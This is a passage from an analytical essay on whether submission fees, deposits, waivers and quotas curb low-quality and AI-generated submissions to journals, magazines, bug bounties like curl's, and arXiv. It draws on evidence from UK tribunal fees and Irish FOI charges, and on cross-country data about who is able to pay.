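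The Journal of Finance refunds its fee if an editor rejects a paper without sending it to referees, unless the paper is a resubmission of one it has already rejected. An author with a 90% chance of such a quick rejection therefore expects to pay about $46 of the $462, and one with a 20% chance expects to pay about $370. On average, the weakest papers are charged least, whereas people who send junk to Cantina lose their deposits. The refund is fair to authors whose papers nobody reviewed, and it still protects the referees. But a magazine with the same rule would collect almost nothing from people who submit machine-written stories, and its editor, the person it most needs to protect, would still have to look at them.

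### Where the deterred papers go

An economist who decides against one journal usually sends the paper to another. If a share *r* of authors try again after each rejection and there are five journals to try, the expected number of attempts per paper is

1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + *r*<sup>3</sup> + *r*<sup>4</sup>

If half of the authors try again each time, that comes to 1.94 attempts. If all of them do, it is five.

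Suppose the first journal's fee makes an author start at the second. If authors always try again, the paper is submitted four times instead of five, so reviewing falls by a fifth. If half of them give up after each rejection, the expected number of submissions falls only from 1.94 to 1.88. The first journal saves all its work on the paper, but reviewers as a whole save about 3%. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces the whole profession's reviewing load only if some authors stop submitting, try fewer journals, or move to journals that use fewer referees.

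Nearly everyone who submits machine-made papers would probably try again after a rejection, because another attempt takes them a minute. They can also submit to journals that charge no fee, which in economics are the lower-ranked ones. A fee at the top journals could therefore leave lower-ranked journals with more machine-made papers.

A writer can send a story to Asimov's instead of Clarkesworld, but only the curl project can fix a flaw in curl, so a researcher who won't pay a fee has nowhere else to take the report. Someone whose chatbot produces reports about any program can use it on a project that doesn't charge.

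### Employment tribunals in Britain

Britain's employment tribunals hear workers' claims about matters such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Claims were free until 29 July 2013, when the government began charging a single claimant £390 in total for simpler claims and £1,200 for more complex ones. It mainly wanted users to bear more of the cost, but it also wanted to discourage weak claims. The trade union UNISON challenged the fees, and the UK Supreme Court reviewed what had happened since their introduction in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017).

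The number of claims fell by 66–70% and stayed down. The government had assumed that every £100 of fee would cut claims by 1–5%, or at most 60% for claims that carried the full £1,200. Its review estimated that an improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8%.

The remaining claims were not stronger. A consistently lower share succeeded after the fees than before, and the government accepted that there was no basis for concluding that only stronger cases were going ahead. Some of the strongest may have settled before reaching a tribunal, which would lower the success rate of the rest. However, the official conciliation service settled a slightly smaller share of filed claims in 2015/16 (31%) than before the fees (33%). Commentators reported that some employers put off negotiating until they saw whether the worker would pay the fee.

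The fees did change the size of the claims. The share of successful race discrimination claims with awards under £3,000 fell from 34% in the year before the fees to 8% in 2015/16, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. Tribunal judges also reported a larger fall in claims for unpaid wages and in claims where no money was at stake, such as those for rest breaks.

Fourie's condition helps to explain this. Suppose a worker has a 70% chance of winning £500 in unpaid wages. A tribunal would normally order her employer to refund the £390 fee if she won, but only about half of the workers who won were paid in full. If the rest got nothing, she would have a 35% chance of collecting £890, which is worth about £310, so she would lose money on average by claiming. Someone with a 20% chance of winning £13,760 for discrimination would have a 10% chance of collecting £14,960, which is worth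 about £1,500, so she would gain on average by paying the £1,200 fee, even though her claim is weaker.

The UK Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees on 26 July 2017 because they effectively prevented some people from getting access to justice. The judges pointed out that county court fees, by contrast, depend on the size of the claim, starting at £50 for online claims of up to £300. An open platform has no legal duty to provide access to justice, but a flat fee would probably still deter people with little to gain, even when their submissions are sound. At a bug bounty, it would probably drive away reports of small flaws before reports of big flaws that are unlikely to be correct.

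### Freedom of information requests in Ireland

From 7 July 2003 people in Ireland had to pay €15 to ask a public body for information, unless the information was about themselves. In *Review of the Operation of the Freedom of Information (Amendment) Act 2003* (O'Reilly, 2004), the country's information commissioner compared requests to 37 public bodies in the first quarters of 2003 and 2004:

| Requests | Change |
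|---|---|
| All requests | Down more than 50% |
| Non-personal information | Down 75% |
| From journalists | Down 83% |
| From businesses | Down 53% |

Requests for personal information, which remained free, went back to about their 2002 level after a brief surge.

The table overstates the fall because news that the government planned to tighten the law had prompted unusually many requests in early 2003. A comparison that avoids those months gives a smaller drop: public bodies received about a third as many non-personal requests in October to December 2003 as in the same months of 2002. BreakingNews.ie's *Freedom of information requests fall* reported 7,216 non-personal requests in 2003 and 3,189 in 2004, a fall of 56%.

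The fall in requests can't all be due to the fee, because the government had also restricted access to some records in April 2003, and people may have expected to get less for their money. The number of personal requests held steady, but this doesn't show which change caused the fall, since the new restrictions mostly concerned cabinet papers and other government business. In Ontario, requests fell by more than 20% after the province introduced a much lower fee than Ireland's in 1996. This suggests that even a small fee can have a noticeable effect, although Ontario's fee was part of a wider package of changes.

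In a June 2004 debate in the Irish parliament, the government defended the €15 charge and complained that media companies seemed unwilling to pay it while expecting taxpayers to cover most of the €125 that a request cost (Oireachtas, 2004). The companies could have afforded it. Journalists sent government departments about 92 requests a month in 2002, for which the fees would have come to about €1,400 a month, shared among all the country's media. Yet by early 2004 they were sending only 28 a month.

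O'Reilly rejected the idea that the fee had eliminated some 2,000 vexatious requests a year. Many requests from journalists were probably speculative, since a reporter often can't tell whether a file contains anything of interest until she sees it. But when a file does, the public gains far more than the reporter, so the amount she will pay is a poor guide to what the request is worth. An open platform that charges a fee has the same problem when a stranger reports a flaw that affects millions of people.

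Some statistics seemed to improve, such as the share of requests that government departments granted in full, which rose from 28% in 2002 to 35% in 2003. O'Reilly expected this, because officials refuse non-personal requests more often and there were now fewer of them. A bug bounty that compared its overall confirmed rate before and after a fee could likewise mistake a change in the mix of reports for better reports. To find out whether reports had improved, it would need to compare reports of the same kind, such as low-severity ones.

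O'Reilly's office charged €150 to hear an appeal about non-personal information, and 50 people dropped the non-personal part of their appeal, presumably to avoid the fee. The office had collected €15,125 in fees by the end of March 2004, far less than it had spent setting up the scheme. Ireland dropped the €15 charge in 2014, and Courts Service of Ireland's *FOI fees* confirms that a first request is now free.

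### Postage in a crossword game

Kraut, Sunder and colleagues (2005), in *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, tested email postage in two laboratory experiments. According to Yale Daily News, groups solved an electronic crossword and earned money for speed and correct answers. Players could email each other questions and answers. Some paid a flat rate, and others paid a small amount for each message.

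Players who paid per message sent fewer messages, to fewer people, and read a larger share of the messages they received. This suggests that the postage made senders more selective. But they also earned less in the game, perhaps because the postage discouraged useful messages. Nobody in the game was a spammer, so the experiments show how a fee affects honest people but not how much it would help by deterring spammers.

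Recipients did not take the postage as a sign that a message was important. Reviewers on a platform with a fee have even less reason to take the fee that way, because every submitter pays it.

### The best case for a fee

The tribunals and the Irish public bodies charged people with widely different amounts at stake. A fee should work better where the stakes are similar, because the people it deters are mostly those with the lowest chance of success. *Submission Fees and Response Times in Academic Publishing* (Cotton, 2013) models a journal that can use both fees and slow decisions to discourage papers with little chance of acceptance. In the model, when authors differ in how easily they can pay or wait, the journal gets the best papers by combining a moderate fee with a moderate delay.

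An example shows why a mixture helps. Suppose that acceptance is worth $2,000 to everyone and that 200 authors have chances of acceptance spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Half are short of money, so a dollar matters five times as much to them. The other half are short of time, so a wait that is as bad as a $100 fee for other people is as bad as a $500 fee for them.

| Barrier | Lowest chance at which authors short of money submit | Lowest chance at which authors short of time submit | Papers | Average chance of success |
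|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 fee | 50% | 10% | 140 | 62% |
| $100 fee and a wait | 30% | 30% | 140 | 65% |

With the mixture, the journal still reads 140 papers, but bad papers by rich authors no longer displace good papers by poor authors.

This mixture stops working well when articles are easy to produce. In the version of the model that Cotton sets out in an online supplement, each author has one article and a rough idea of how good it is. Waiting a year is a sacrifice for that author, but it hardly matters to someone who can generate another article that afternoon. Azar, in *The Academic Review Process*, had already warned that faster decisions would attract more low-quality papers, and suggested remedies including higher fees and longer waits for weak papers. If waiting no longer deters the people a journal most wants to deter, only the fee is left to do so. The journal is then back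 in the first row of the table, and Lawford (2026) found in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* that a fee used alone can price some authors out.

But the ease of producing reports with a chatbot also strengthens the argument for charging a fee. At curl's average reward, a researcher needs at least a 52% chance of success to make 20 hours of careful work worthwhile, and a $100 fee raises that only to 61%. The same fee raises the chance a chatbot user needs from almost nothing to 8.7%. Most machine-made reports have probably had a chance well below 8.7%, so the fee could remove a large number of them. It would deter few careful researchers, because few would have a chance between 52% and 61%.

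Elsevier received about 20% more articles in 2025 than in 2024, and Springer Nature over 30% more, according to Achim (2026) in *The Verification Bottleneck*. Achim also reports that a 2026 working paper by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, *One Prompt, One Paper*, showed that well-chosen fees can prevent the losses such growth would otherwise cause. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) explains that better checking alone may not be enough, because the queue can grow even as checking speeds up if the cost of generating papers falls quickly enough.

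### Senders who can't tell their good work from their bad

All of these arguments depend on senders having some idea of their chances. Someone who can't tell which 50 of his 1,000 generated reports are valid will send either all of them or none. With a $2,500 reward and a $100 fee, he still profits by sending them all. With a $1,150 reward he sends none, which saves the project 6,000 hours of review but leaves 50 real flaws unreported. The fee doesn't improve the mixture of reports he sends in either case.

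Suppose he now has a rough test that recognizes 80% of the valid reports and wrongly passes 10% of the others. It passes 135 reports, of which 40 are valid, so each of the 135 is worth about $340 on average. The 865 that fail include ten valid ones and are worth about $13 each on average. Without a fee, he would still gain by sending those too. With a $100 fee, he sends only the 135. The confirmed rate rises from 5% to 30%, and the reviewers spend 20 hours per valid flaw instead of 120. A $10 fee would not have this effect, because he would still gain by sending reports worth $13.

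This is the best reason to expect a fee to work for bug reports, because an AI agent that finds a flaw can usually also try to reproduce it.

A small fee may stop people from sending obviously unsuitable work, but magazines can't count on it to raise the quality of submissions. The Sun, an American literary magazine, charges $2.50. In Literary Hub's *The Rise of the Submission Industrial Complex*, David Mahaffey of The Sun recalls that the magazine was receiving around 36,000 submissions a year when it began charging, and that thousands were entirely unsuitable, including a chemistry paper. But at Clarkesworld's rates, anyone who thought a 5,000-word story had better than a 1 in 240 chance of selling would still pay $2.50.

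### Charging more for bigger claims

Achim suggests a different kind of fee, one that rises with a paper's scope. In his model, researchers choose how ambitious a paper to write, and editors treat ambition as a sign of quality because weaker researchers used to find ambitious work too hard to imitate. AI makes it easier to imitate, but the fee can discourage weaker researchers from doing so. In his example with two types of researcher, the fee lets the editor do as well as if she could see their quality directly, provided that papers are easy enough to produce.

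Bug bounties could charge higher fees for claims of more severe flaws. GitHub pays $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one. Suppose an expert has a 50% chance of being right about whatever she reports, and a pretender has a 1% chance. A pretender who claims a critical flaw can expect $100 on average, so a $150 fee would deter him. But if GitHub charged everyone $150, it would also deter the expert from reporting a low-severity flaw, since she would expect only $125. Charging $10 for low-severity claims and $150 for critical ones would deter the pretender from making either claim without deterring the expert. It would also discourage people from exaggerating a flaw's severity, which Cantina now punishes by keeping their deposit.

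A fee works only if honest researchers are much more likely to succeed than pretenders. If AI tools gave a pretender a 10% chance of success, his critical claims would be worth $1,000 each on average, and a fee high enough to deter him would be more than many honest researchers could pay upfront.

A platform could also charge more for work made with AI. *AI and Publication Commons* models journals that receive more AI-assisted papers than their reviewers can handle. If a journal can see who used AI, it can get the best possible result by charging fees for submissions and AI use and paying its reviewers. If it can't, the next best option is a separate track that authors can choose for AI-assisted papers, with less prestige and rougher reviews. Clarkesworld refuses AI-assisted stories, so neither arrangement would suit it.

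## In which countries is a small payment a large obstacle?

In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg wrote of the people sending AI-generated security reports to the curl project: "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time." The programmer Simon Willison quoted the post on his blog. A commenter on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, proposed a small fee that the project would refund when it paid the bounty, so that only people who hadn't properly tested their findings would lose money.

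Stenberg has so far decided against charging a fee. International payments are complicated, refunds and disputes would add to the team's work, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. He hasn't ruled out a fee in the future.

At curl's early 2026 rate of more than one report a day, spending ten minutes on each deposit and its refund would take about 60 hours a year, or 20 weeks' work for a volunteer who has three hours a week. If a payment company charged 30 cents plus 3% of every payment and kept that fee after a refund, each $10 deposit would also cost somebody 60 cents, even when the report was honest. A spammer who forfeited his deposit could ask his bank to reverse the payment, and the project would then have to argue its case to the bank.

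Whether a fee would keep out someone with real findings depends largely on where they live. Some people have no way to pay online, and others have accounts that don't work across borders. Many could pay, but the fee would be a large part of their income.

### People with no way to pay online

World Bank (2025), which draws on interviews with about 145,000 adults in 141 economies during 2024, reports that 79% of the world's adults have an account with a bank or a mobile money provider. (Mobile money lets people store and send money by phone without a bank.) The other 1.3 billion have neither, and more than 650 million of them live in Bangladesh, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. The most common reason they give is that they don't have enough money to need an account. World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025) adds that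 about 530 million of the adults without accounts own a smartphone, so they could write and submit something but not pay a fee for it.

An account isn't always enough, because foreign websites usually want a card. Voronoi, a data visualization site, puts debit card ownership at about half of all adults, and 87% in high-income countries. The regional tables in World Bank's *The Little Data Book on Financial Inclusion* (2025) don't list cards separately, but they do count accounts that people use with either a card or a phone. For low- and middle-income countries, the shares of adults are:

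| Region | Any account | Account used with a card or phone | Mobile money account |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia and Pacific | 83% | 75% | 7% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 78% | 61% | 8% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 70% | 54% | 37% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 58% | 49% | 40% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 53% | 38% | 11% |
| South Asia | 78% | 29% | 22% |

Even the second column overstates how many people could pay a foreign platform, because it includes mobile money. In Sub-Saharan Africa, a fifth of adults have mobile money and no other account, so they cannot pay a platform that takes only cards. Online shopping gives a lower estimate. About 36% of adults in low- and middle-income countries bought something online in 2024, but a third of them paid on delivery, so roughly 24% of adults paid online.

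Many people without accounts are also offline and wouldn't be submitting anything. A payment excludes more would-be contributors in countries where more people use the internet than have an account. If every account holder in a country were online, the internet users left over would still have no account, so the difference between the two shares gives a minimum:

| Country | Adults with an account | Adults online | Internet users without an account |
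|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 23% | 94% | at least 76% |
| Nicaragua | 23% | 75% | at least 69% |
| Iraq | 30% | 76% | at least 61% |
| Jordan | 46% | 89% | at least 48% |
| Mexico | 53% | 78% | at least 32% |
| Philippines | 50% | 71% | at least 30% |
| Egypt | 43% | 55% | at least 22% |

X tested a $1 annual fee in the Philippines and New Zealand. About three in ten Filipino internet users had no account of any kind to pay from, if 2024 figures are a fair guide, while 98% of adults in New Zealand had one.

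India, Kenya and Nigeria have more account holders than internet users, so this method gives no minimum for them. Most internet users there can probably make some kind of payment, though perhaps not to another country. In India 89% of adults have an account, but only 48% made or received a digital payment during the year.

Newcomers are less likely to have an account than these averages suggest. Worldwide, 69% of people aged 15 to 24 have one, compared with 81% of older adults, and some countries don't let people open one before they turn 21. In Pakistan, women are 30 percentage points less likely than men to have an account. Microfinance Gateway's *Financial Inclusion* attributes the reversal of some earlier gains in access in the Middle East and North Africa to instability.

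### Accounts that don't work across borders

Payment companies themselves exclude fewer payers than one might expect. According to Stripe's *Global businesses*, businesses in 46 countries and regions can use Stripe, and they can sell to customers in more than 195. Cantina, which collects its bug bounty deposits through Stripe, can therefore take a card payment from almost anywhere.

Limits on which countries a payment company serves matter more to platforms collecting a fee than to people paying one. Carepatron's *Why can't I connect my account to Stripe Express*, a help page for its health-practice software, lists the countries where people can open a Stripe account. India and Indonesia have only preview access, and Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Côte d'Ivoire are covered through Paystack, an African payment company. Pakistan, the Philippines and Vietnam aren't on the list. A literary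 magazine in Manila that wanted to charge writers $2.50 would need to use another payment company or Stripe's service for setting up an American company from abroad, which is a lot of work to collect such a small fee.

Sanctions can stop payments even from people who have bank accounts. In Russia, 79% of adults have an account, but cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad after Visa and Mastercard suspended their operations there in March 2022. In Iran, 91% of adults have one, but American sanctions cut Iranian banks off from the international card networks. HackerOne kept accepting reports from Russian researchers, but if it had required a deposit, most of them probably couldn't have submitted any.

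A deposit creates a further problem because the platform has to send the money back. If a country came under sanctions while its researchers had reports open, the platform might not be allowed to return their deposits.

Governments and banks also limit foreign payments to save scarce dollars. In 2022 several large Nigerian banks cut what customers could spend abroad on ordinary cards to $20 a month, and some later stopped such payments. Banks eased the limits in 2025. The $20 limit would have let a writer pay two $10 fees a month but kept a researcher from putting up a $100 deposit, however much money she had. Nigeria is among the ten countries that send Clarkesworld the most stories.

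### How many hours of income a fee takes

The World Bank sorts countries into four groups by average income per person. The table converts three fees into working time, assuming that a person earns the average income in 2,000 hours, or 250 eight-hour days.

| Country group | Examples | Average income a year | $1 | $10 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Ethiopia, Uganda | $755 | 2.6 hours | 3.3 days | 33 days |
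| Lower middle income | Nigeria, Pakistan | $2,511 | 48 minutes | 1 day | 10 days |
| Upper middle income | Brazil, Mexico | $10,563 | 11 minutes | 1.9 hours | 2.4 days |
| High income | Germany, United States | $48,441 | 2.5 minutes | 25 minutes | 4.1 hours |

The table's figures are averages over everyone, including children, and they count company profits as well as wages. High earners pull the average up, so the median person in most countries has less. But a programmer in Lagos who can find flaws in curl probably earns well above the Nigerian average. The table is therefore a better guide to how the burden differs between countries than to how large it is for any one submitter.

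For a writer who cares only about expected money, paying a $10 fee for a chance at a $600 story payment is worthwhile if that chance is better than 1 in 60, whether the writer lives in Uganda or Germany. The $600 also matters more to a poorer writer, since it is nearly a year's average income in a low-income country.

Researchers in poorer countries can afford fewer failed reports. If 15% of a researcher's reports are valid, she has about a one in five chance of getting nothing from her first ten. With a $100 fee, ten failures cost $1,000, which is a week's work at the average income in high-income countries and 100 working days' in lower-middle-income countries. A researcher in the second group might have to give up after two or three reports, even though her odds are as good as anyone's.

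A flat fee discourages people in poor countries more than people in rich ones, whether or not their submissions are automated. It therefore suits Clarkesworld poorly, since the United States is now the magazine's main source of machine-written stories. A fee would have to be about $193 for the average person in a high-income country to work as many hours to earn it as the average person in a lower-middle-income country works to earn $10.

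### Deposits and people without savings

A refundable $100 deposit is still an obstacle for an honest researcher who can't advance the money, however little interest she would lose on it. In 2024 only 44% of adults in low-income countries and 41% in lower-middle-income countries could get extra money within 30 days without difficulty, compared with 75% in upper-middle-income countries. In South Asia the share was 31%, and among women there it was 24%.

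Fourie makes this point about journals and compares other ways to time the payment. A journal could let authors pay later, whether or not it accepts the paper. If the fee were large enough to offset the delay, it would discourage the same authors as an upfront fee but spare those who are short of cash today. This works only if the journal can collect the money. A university author who wants to submit again has a reason to pay, but someone who has sent a bug bounty program 50 worthless reports can abandon the account along with the debt.

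A platform could instead charge only the authors whose work it accepts. Clarkesworld could deduct $10 from the $600 it pays for a 5,000-word story. This would exclude nobody, but it also wouldn't deter anyone, because a sender whose stories are all rejected never pays. Fourie's model also predicts that when authors lose nothing by waiting, a fee due only on acceptance doesn't deter anyone with any chance of success, as long as the fee is smaller than the prize.

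### Paying in cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency lets people pay without a card or a bank's permission. A researcher whose bank blocks foreign payments could send a deposit in USDC, the dollar-linked coin that Cantina formerly required. If the coins are burned (permanently destroyed) instead of paid to the platform, no company has to accept money from a sanctioned country.

She would first have to get the coins, though. People usually buy them at an exchange with a bank transfer or a card, and she has neither. Exchanges also generally ask for documents that some people can't supply. Buying from a private dealer avoids both problems but adds a markup and a risk of fraud. These costs are proportionally highest for small payments. If it costs $3 to buy and send $10 worth of coins, she pays 30% extra, and she may pay again to convert a refund into money she can spend.

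The law is another barrier. China has treated cryptocurrency transactions as illegal since 2021, so a Chinese researcher who burned coins to report a bug could get into legal trouble. If a researcher's deposit is refunded in a coin whose price isn't tied to the dollar, it may also be worth less than when she paid it. Dollar-linked coins mostly solve this problem. Stripe now offers accounts that hold them in more than 100 additional countries, but those accounts don't yet support payments there.

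Crypto deposits mainly help people who already own cryptocurrency. People who look for flaws in Solana software are likely to have some SOL, so this is a small problem for Firedancer, but it would be a large one for a magazine that hopes to receive work from first-time authors in Ghana.

### Lower prices for poorer countries

A platform could charge everyone the same share of their country's average income. If people in high-income countries paid $10, the fee would be about $2.18 in the upper-middle-income group, 52 cents in the lower-middle-income group and 16 cents in the low-income group. A payment company that charged 30 cents per transaction would take more than half of the 52-cent fee, and its charge would exceed the 16-cent fee. Selling credit for several submissions at once would reduce this loss, but people would again have to pay more upfront.

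Adjusting the fee by country makes the burden more equal but the deterrent less equal, because the reward is the same everywhere. At 16 cents, sending a story to Clarkesworld is profitable on average if the chance of selling it is better than 1 in 3,750, compared with 1 in 60 at $10. Someone with very little money may feel the 16 cents as keenly as an American feels $10, and would then still choose submissions carefully. But someone who submits many stories in the hope that one sells would send many more at the lower price.

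If the fee were lower in poor countries, people in rich countries would claim to live there. This takes seconds in a web form, and a VPN makes the claim look true. The platform could use the card number to check which country's bank issued the payment card. This is much harder to fake, but a sender can pay someone who has the right card. If the standard fee were $100 and the adjusted fee in a low-income country were $1.56, an accomplice there could pay for 500 submissions for $780 instead of $50,000, which leaves plenty of money for a commission. The platform could limit submissions per card, and the sender would then need more accomplices.

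The card check would also charge some honest people the wrong price. A Nigerian student in London with a British card would pay the full price, while a rich businessman in Lagos would get the discount. People without any card still couldn't pay.

### Waivers, free first submissions and sponsors

Waivers have the longest record of any remedy. Fourie's census of 500 economics journals found that 88 reported a waiver for authors in low-income countries and 18 reported a student rate. Editors can therefore run such schemes, but the census covers published policies, so it doesn't measure how many authors use the schemes, how many make false claims, or who gives up despite them. Fourie cites a 2023 study by Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan, which found that submission fees narrow the choice of journals for accounting and finance authors with fewer resources.

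Waiving a fee for poorer authors can also raise it for everyone else, if the journal wants to keep the same number of submissions. Suppose 1,000 authors are considering a journal that charges $100. The most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $500 for 800 of them, and between $0 and $100 for the other 200, who have less money. Without a waiver, 640 of the richer authors submit and almost none of the poorer ones. A full waiver brings in all 200 poorer authors, so the journal has 840 papers to review with the same $64,000 in fees. To get back to 640 papers, it would have to charge the richer authors $225. If it instead kept the $100 fee and charged the poorer authors half price, about 100 of them would submit and it would earn an extra $5,000.

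Fourie points out that a waiver raises the average quality of submissions only if the authors it lets in have better papers than the rest. A bug bounty could easily meet that condition if it were in curl's position in 2025, when fewer than 5% of reports were valid. But a waiver for a whole country also lets in that country's spammers. Journals can ask for a university affiliation as evidence, although an author may be able to qualify by adding a colleague in an eligible country to the paper. A magazine or a bug bounty usually has only the submitter's word.

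Platforms can avoid the question of country by making everyone's first submission free, much as IJCAI did for authors with a single paper. A first-time writer in Niger then needs neither money nor proof of where she lives, but the platform has to know that the submission is her first. A spammer will pay the fee or buy a new identity, whichever is cheaper. If the platform identifies people by phone number and charges a $10 fee, a spammer can buy fake Russian verifications at 8 cents each and make 500 submissions for $40 instead of $5,000. If it requires an official document and a fake costs $30, the spammer will pay the fee, but the document check will shut out some of the people the free submission was supposed to help.

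Free first submissions also don't deter people who send one bad submission and leave. At a magazine where most authors send only one or two stories a year, most submissions might be free.

A sponsor, such as a university, a software company or a charity, could instead pay the deposits of people who can't. Suppose a sponsor sets aside $1,000 to cover $100 deposits, and reviews take a month. The money can cover ten reports at a time, or 120 a year. If the platform wrongly keeps 3% of honest reporters' deposits, the sponsor loses $360 a year. If spammers use the sponsorship and the platform keeps 20% of the deposits, the sponsor loses money at a rate of $2,400 a year, which would use up the fund in about five months.

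Sponsors therefore have a good reason to check whom they support, and they can do so without knowing anyone's income or nationality. They will probably find it easiest to support people they already know, such as students at a university or members of a local security group. A self-taught researcher in a small town in Pakistan may have as much trouble finding a sponsor as finding the $100.

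## Do quotas, vouching or automatic sorting work better?

The machine-written stories that flooded Clarkesworld in 2023 were so bad that the magazine would have lost nothing by rejecting them all. During 2026 that stopped being true of security reports. Most of the useful ones now come from people working with AI, so a filter that rejected reports made with AI would discard reports of real flaws along with the junk.

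### curl after the bounty

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved from HackerOne to GitHub's reporting form. Two weeks later, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that fewer reports were arriving, although some AI slop had already turned up in the new inbox. The team found GitHub's form unsuitable and went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying anyone.

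Reports then came in faster than ever, but in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, Stenberg described the slop problem as over. The confirmed rate had recovered too:

| Period | Reward | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Real bugs that didn't affect security |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | Yes | 15.4% | 19.4% |
| 2025 | Yes | Under 5% | No figure |
| Earlier in 2026, after the bounty | No | 15–16% | About 43% |
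| Anthropic's scan, November 2026 | No | 11% | 80% |

The November figure is lower partly because curl's team had become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, as Stenberg explained.

Curl ended its bounty at almost the same time as better AI tools arrived, so either could explain the improvement. Asked on social media what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He is probably mostly right. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. HackerOne also dates its surge in AI-driven reports to February, and most of its clients still pay bounties. Ending the bounty may have driven off some people who sent junk for money, but nobody can say how many.

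Ending the payments didn't drive off the people who find real flaws. By late November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 87 in the almost seven years when it paid for them. Some of the 81 came from scans that the team had agreed to, and others from researchers who want the credit. Each confirmed vulnerability gets an entry in a public catalog, and one reporter whose finding curl had classed as an ordinary bug spent months trying unsuccessfully to get the catalog's administrators to overrule the team.

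By the fall of 2026, Stenberg had written that curl received hundreds of reports within a few months and that AI played some part in every one, so AI use no longer helps the team tell good reports from bad. It may still be a useful warning sign elsewhere. Lawford cites research on the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. Most of the extra manuscripts contained a lot of AI-generated text, and editors were much more likely to reject such manuscripts without review.

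With the confirmed rate back at 15%, curl's reviewers spend about a third as much time per vulnerability found as they did in 2025. But they have twice as many reports to read, and most are worth reading, so the project would need a way to limit the work or share it out.

### Two papers a month

arXiv is a free archive where scientists post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer experts check that each paper is a suitable piece of research, without reviewing it in detail. The archive received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets, roughly one for every four or five papers, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

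Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two papers per calendar month. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Before AI, few people could produce papers fast enough to be a problem, and moderators dealt with them individually.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, summarized how arXiv counts. The limit covers all subjects together, and rejected papers use up a slot, so sending a bad paper has a price even though no money changes hands. Papers that a co-author submits don't count. arXiv also keeps its 2024 rule that nobody may have more than three submissions in progress at once.

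The limit has had no obvious effect on total submissions to arXiv. The server received about 42,000 papers in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Growth over the previous two years averaged about 3% a month. One month is weak evidence, and October's total might have been even higher without the limit.

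A cap of two papers a month affects only people who would have sent more. If 1,000 people had sent five papers each in September, cutting them to two would have removed 3,000 papers, or about 7% of the total. People who reach the cap can also ask their co-authors to submit the rest. The blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this. A group of five could submit ten papers a month by taking turns.

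Some journals instead count a submission against every author's limit. From January 2027 the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit each listed author to three submissions a year. *The Accounting Review* allows eight new papers in any 24 months. Such rules are harder to get around, but they penalize collaboration. A professor who helps six students with a paper each would use up two years' allowance at the first journal. It would be gentler to divide each submission among its authors, so that four co-authors each used a quarter of a slot, but this would also give groups a reason to add names.

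The right limit also depends on how much harm a delay causes. A scientist with three papers can hold one back for a month without much harm. Someone who finds five security flaws but may report only two a month would have to wait two months to report the fifth, leaving it open to attackers. When Anthropic sent curl 45 findings at once, Stenberg accepted the whole batch and spread out the work by entering the findings in the project's tracker over several days.

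### Quotas and fees at the same workload

Lawford compares a quota with a submission fee set to give reviewers the same amount of work. Suppose each author has ten papers, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and reviewers can read an average of two per author.

Under a quota, everyone submits their best two papers. The best of ten such papers averages 10/11, or 0.91, and the second best 9/11, or 0.82, so the average quality is 0.86. Under a fee, the journal raises the price until authors submit only papers better than 0.8. If the fee affects everyone equally, that also averages two papers per author, but the papers' average quality is 0.90.

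The fee works better than the quota because it lets some authors submit more papers than others. About a third of authors happen to have three or more papers above 0.8, and about one in nine has none. Under the two-paper quota, an author with four excellent papers has to hold two back, while an author with nothing good sends two mediocre ones.

But a fee doesn't affect everyone equally. Lawford gives each author a sensitivity to the fee, which might depend on income or on whether a university pays. Sensitive authors submit only their very best work, and the others send papers from further down their list. Measure the spread by the coefficient of variation, *CV*, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. With *M* papers per author and *K* slots, and if authors' papers are equally good on average and nobody is priced out completely, the quota does at least as well as the fee when

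*CV*<sup>2</sup> ≥ *K* / [(*M* − *K*)(*M* + 1)]

For ten papers and two slots, the right-hand side is 2/88, so the quota wins once sensitivity varies by more than about 15%.

The variation is far greater than that on an open platform that accepts work from every country. Average income in high-income countries is about 64 times that in low-income countries, and some authors can have an employer pay the fee. In the model, though, the fee does better if the authors least burdened by it also have the best papers, as might happen if rich universities both pay fees and support better research.

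Fees get worse as papers become easier to produce. Suppose that half of the authors feel the fee 1.5 times as strongly as the other half, and that reviewers can still read two papers per author. Lawford's formulas then give:

| Papers each author has | Submissions per less sensitive author | Submissions per more sensitive author | Average quality with a fee | Average quality with a quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
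| 4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

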